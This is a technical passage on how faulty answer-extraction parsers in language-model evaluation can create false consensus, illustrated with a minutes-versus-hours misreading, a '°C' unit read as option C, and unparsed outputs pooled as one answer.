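A parser that makes the same mistake on every sample raises consensus instead of lowering it. Suppose a question asks for a time in hours, and all 16 traces end with "The journey takes 0.75 hours, or 45 minutes." A parser that takes the last number records 45 every time, so consensus is perfect but the recorded answer is wrong, even though the traces are sound.

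If the entailment check compares the trace with "45 hours", answer support is low and RAFS raises a silent-failure flag. Under RAFS, the next step is to solve the problem again, although reading the existing trace correctly would be enough. If the same parser reads the new solution, it may record 45 again, which would seem to confirm the error. If the check instead takes 45 to mean minutes, the output could pass without a warning.

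Jo and colleagues found that an extraction rule read a unit as option C, and the same error could also cause false agreement. If a question's options are all temperatures in °C, the rule might record option C whichever temperature the model chose. Shuffling the options would expose the fault, because the recorded letter would stay the same when the chosen temperature moved to a different letter.

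Missing answers can have the same effect. If a system groups all unparsed outputs under "no answer", a parser that fails on 15 of 16 samples produces high consensus. Discarding those outputs is no safer, because it leaves a single sample, which counts as full consensus. A system should report the number of unparsed outputs alongside consensus. It should also repeat extraction on a subset of questions with unanimous answers, since the extraction flag would never select them.
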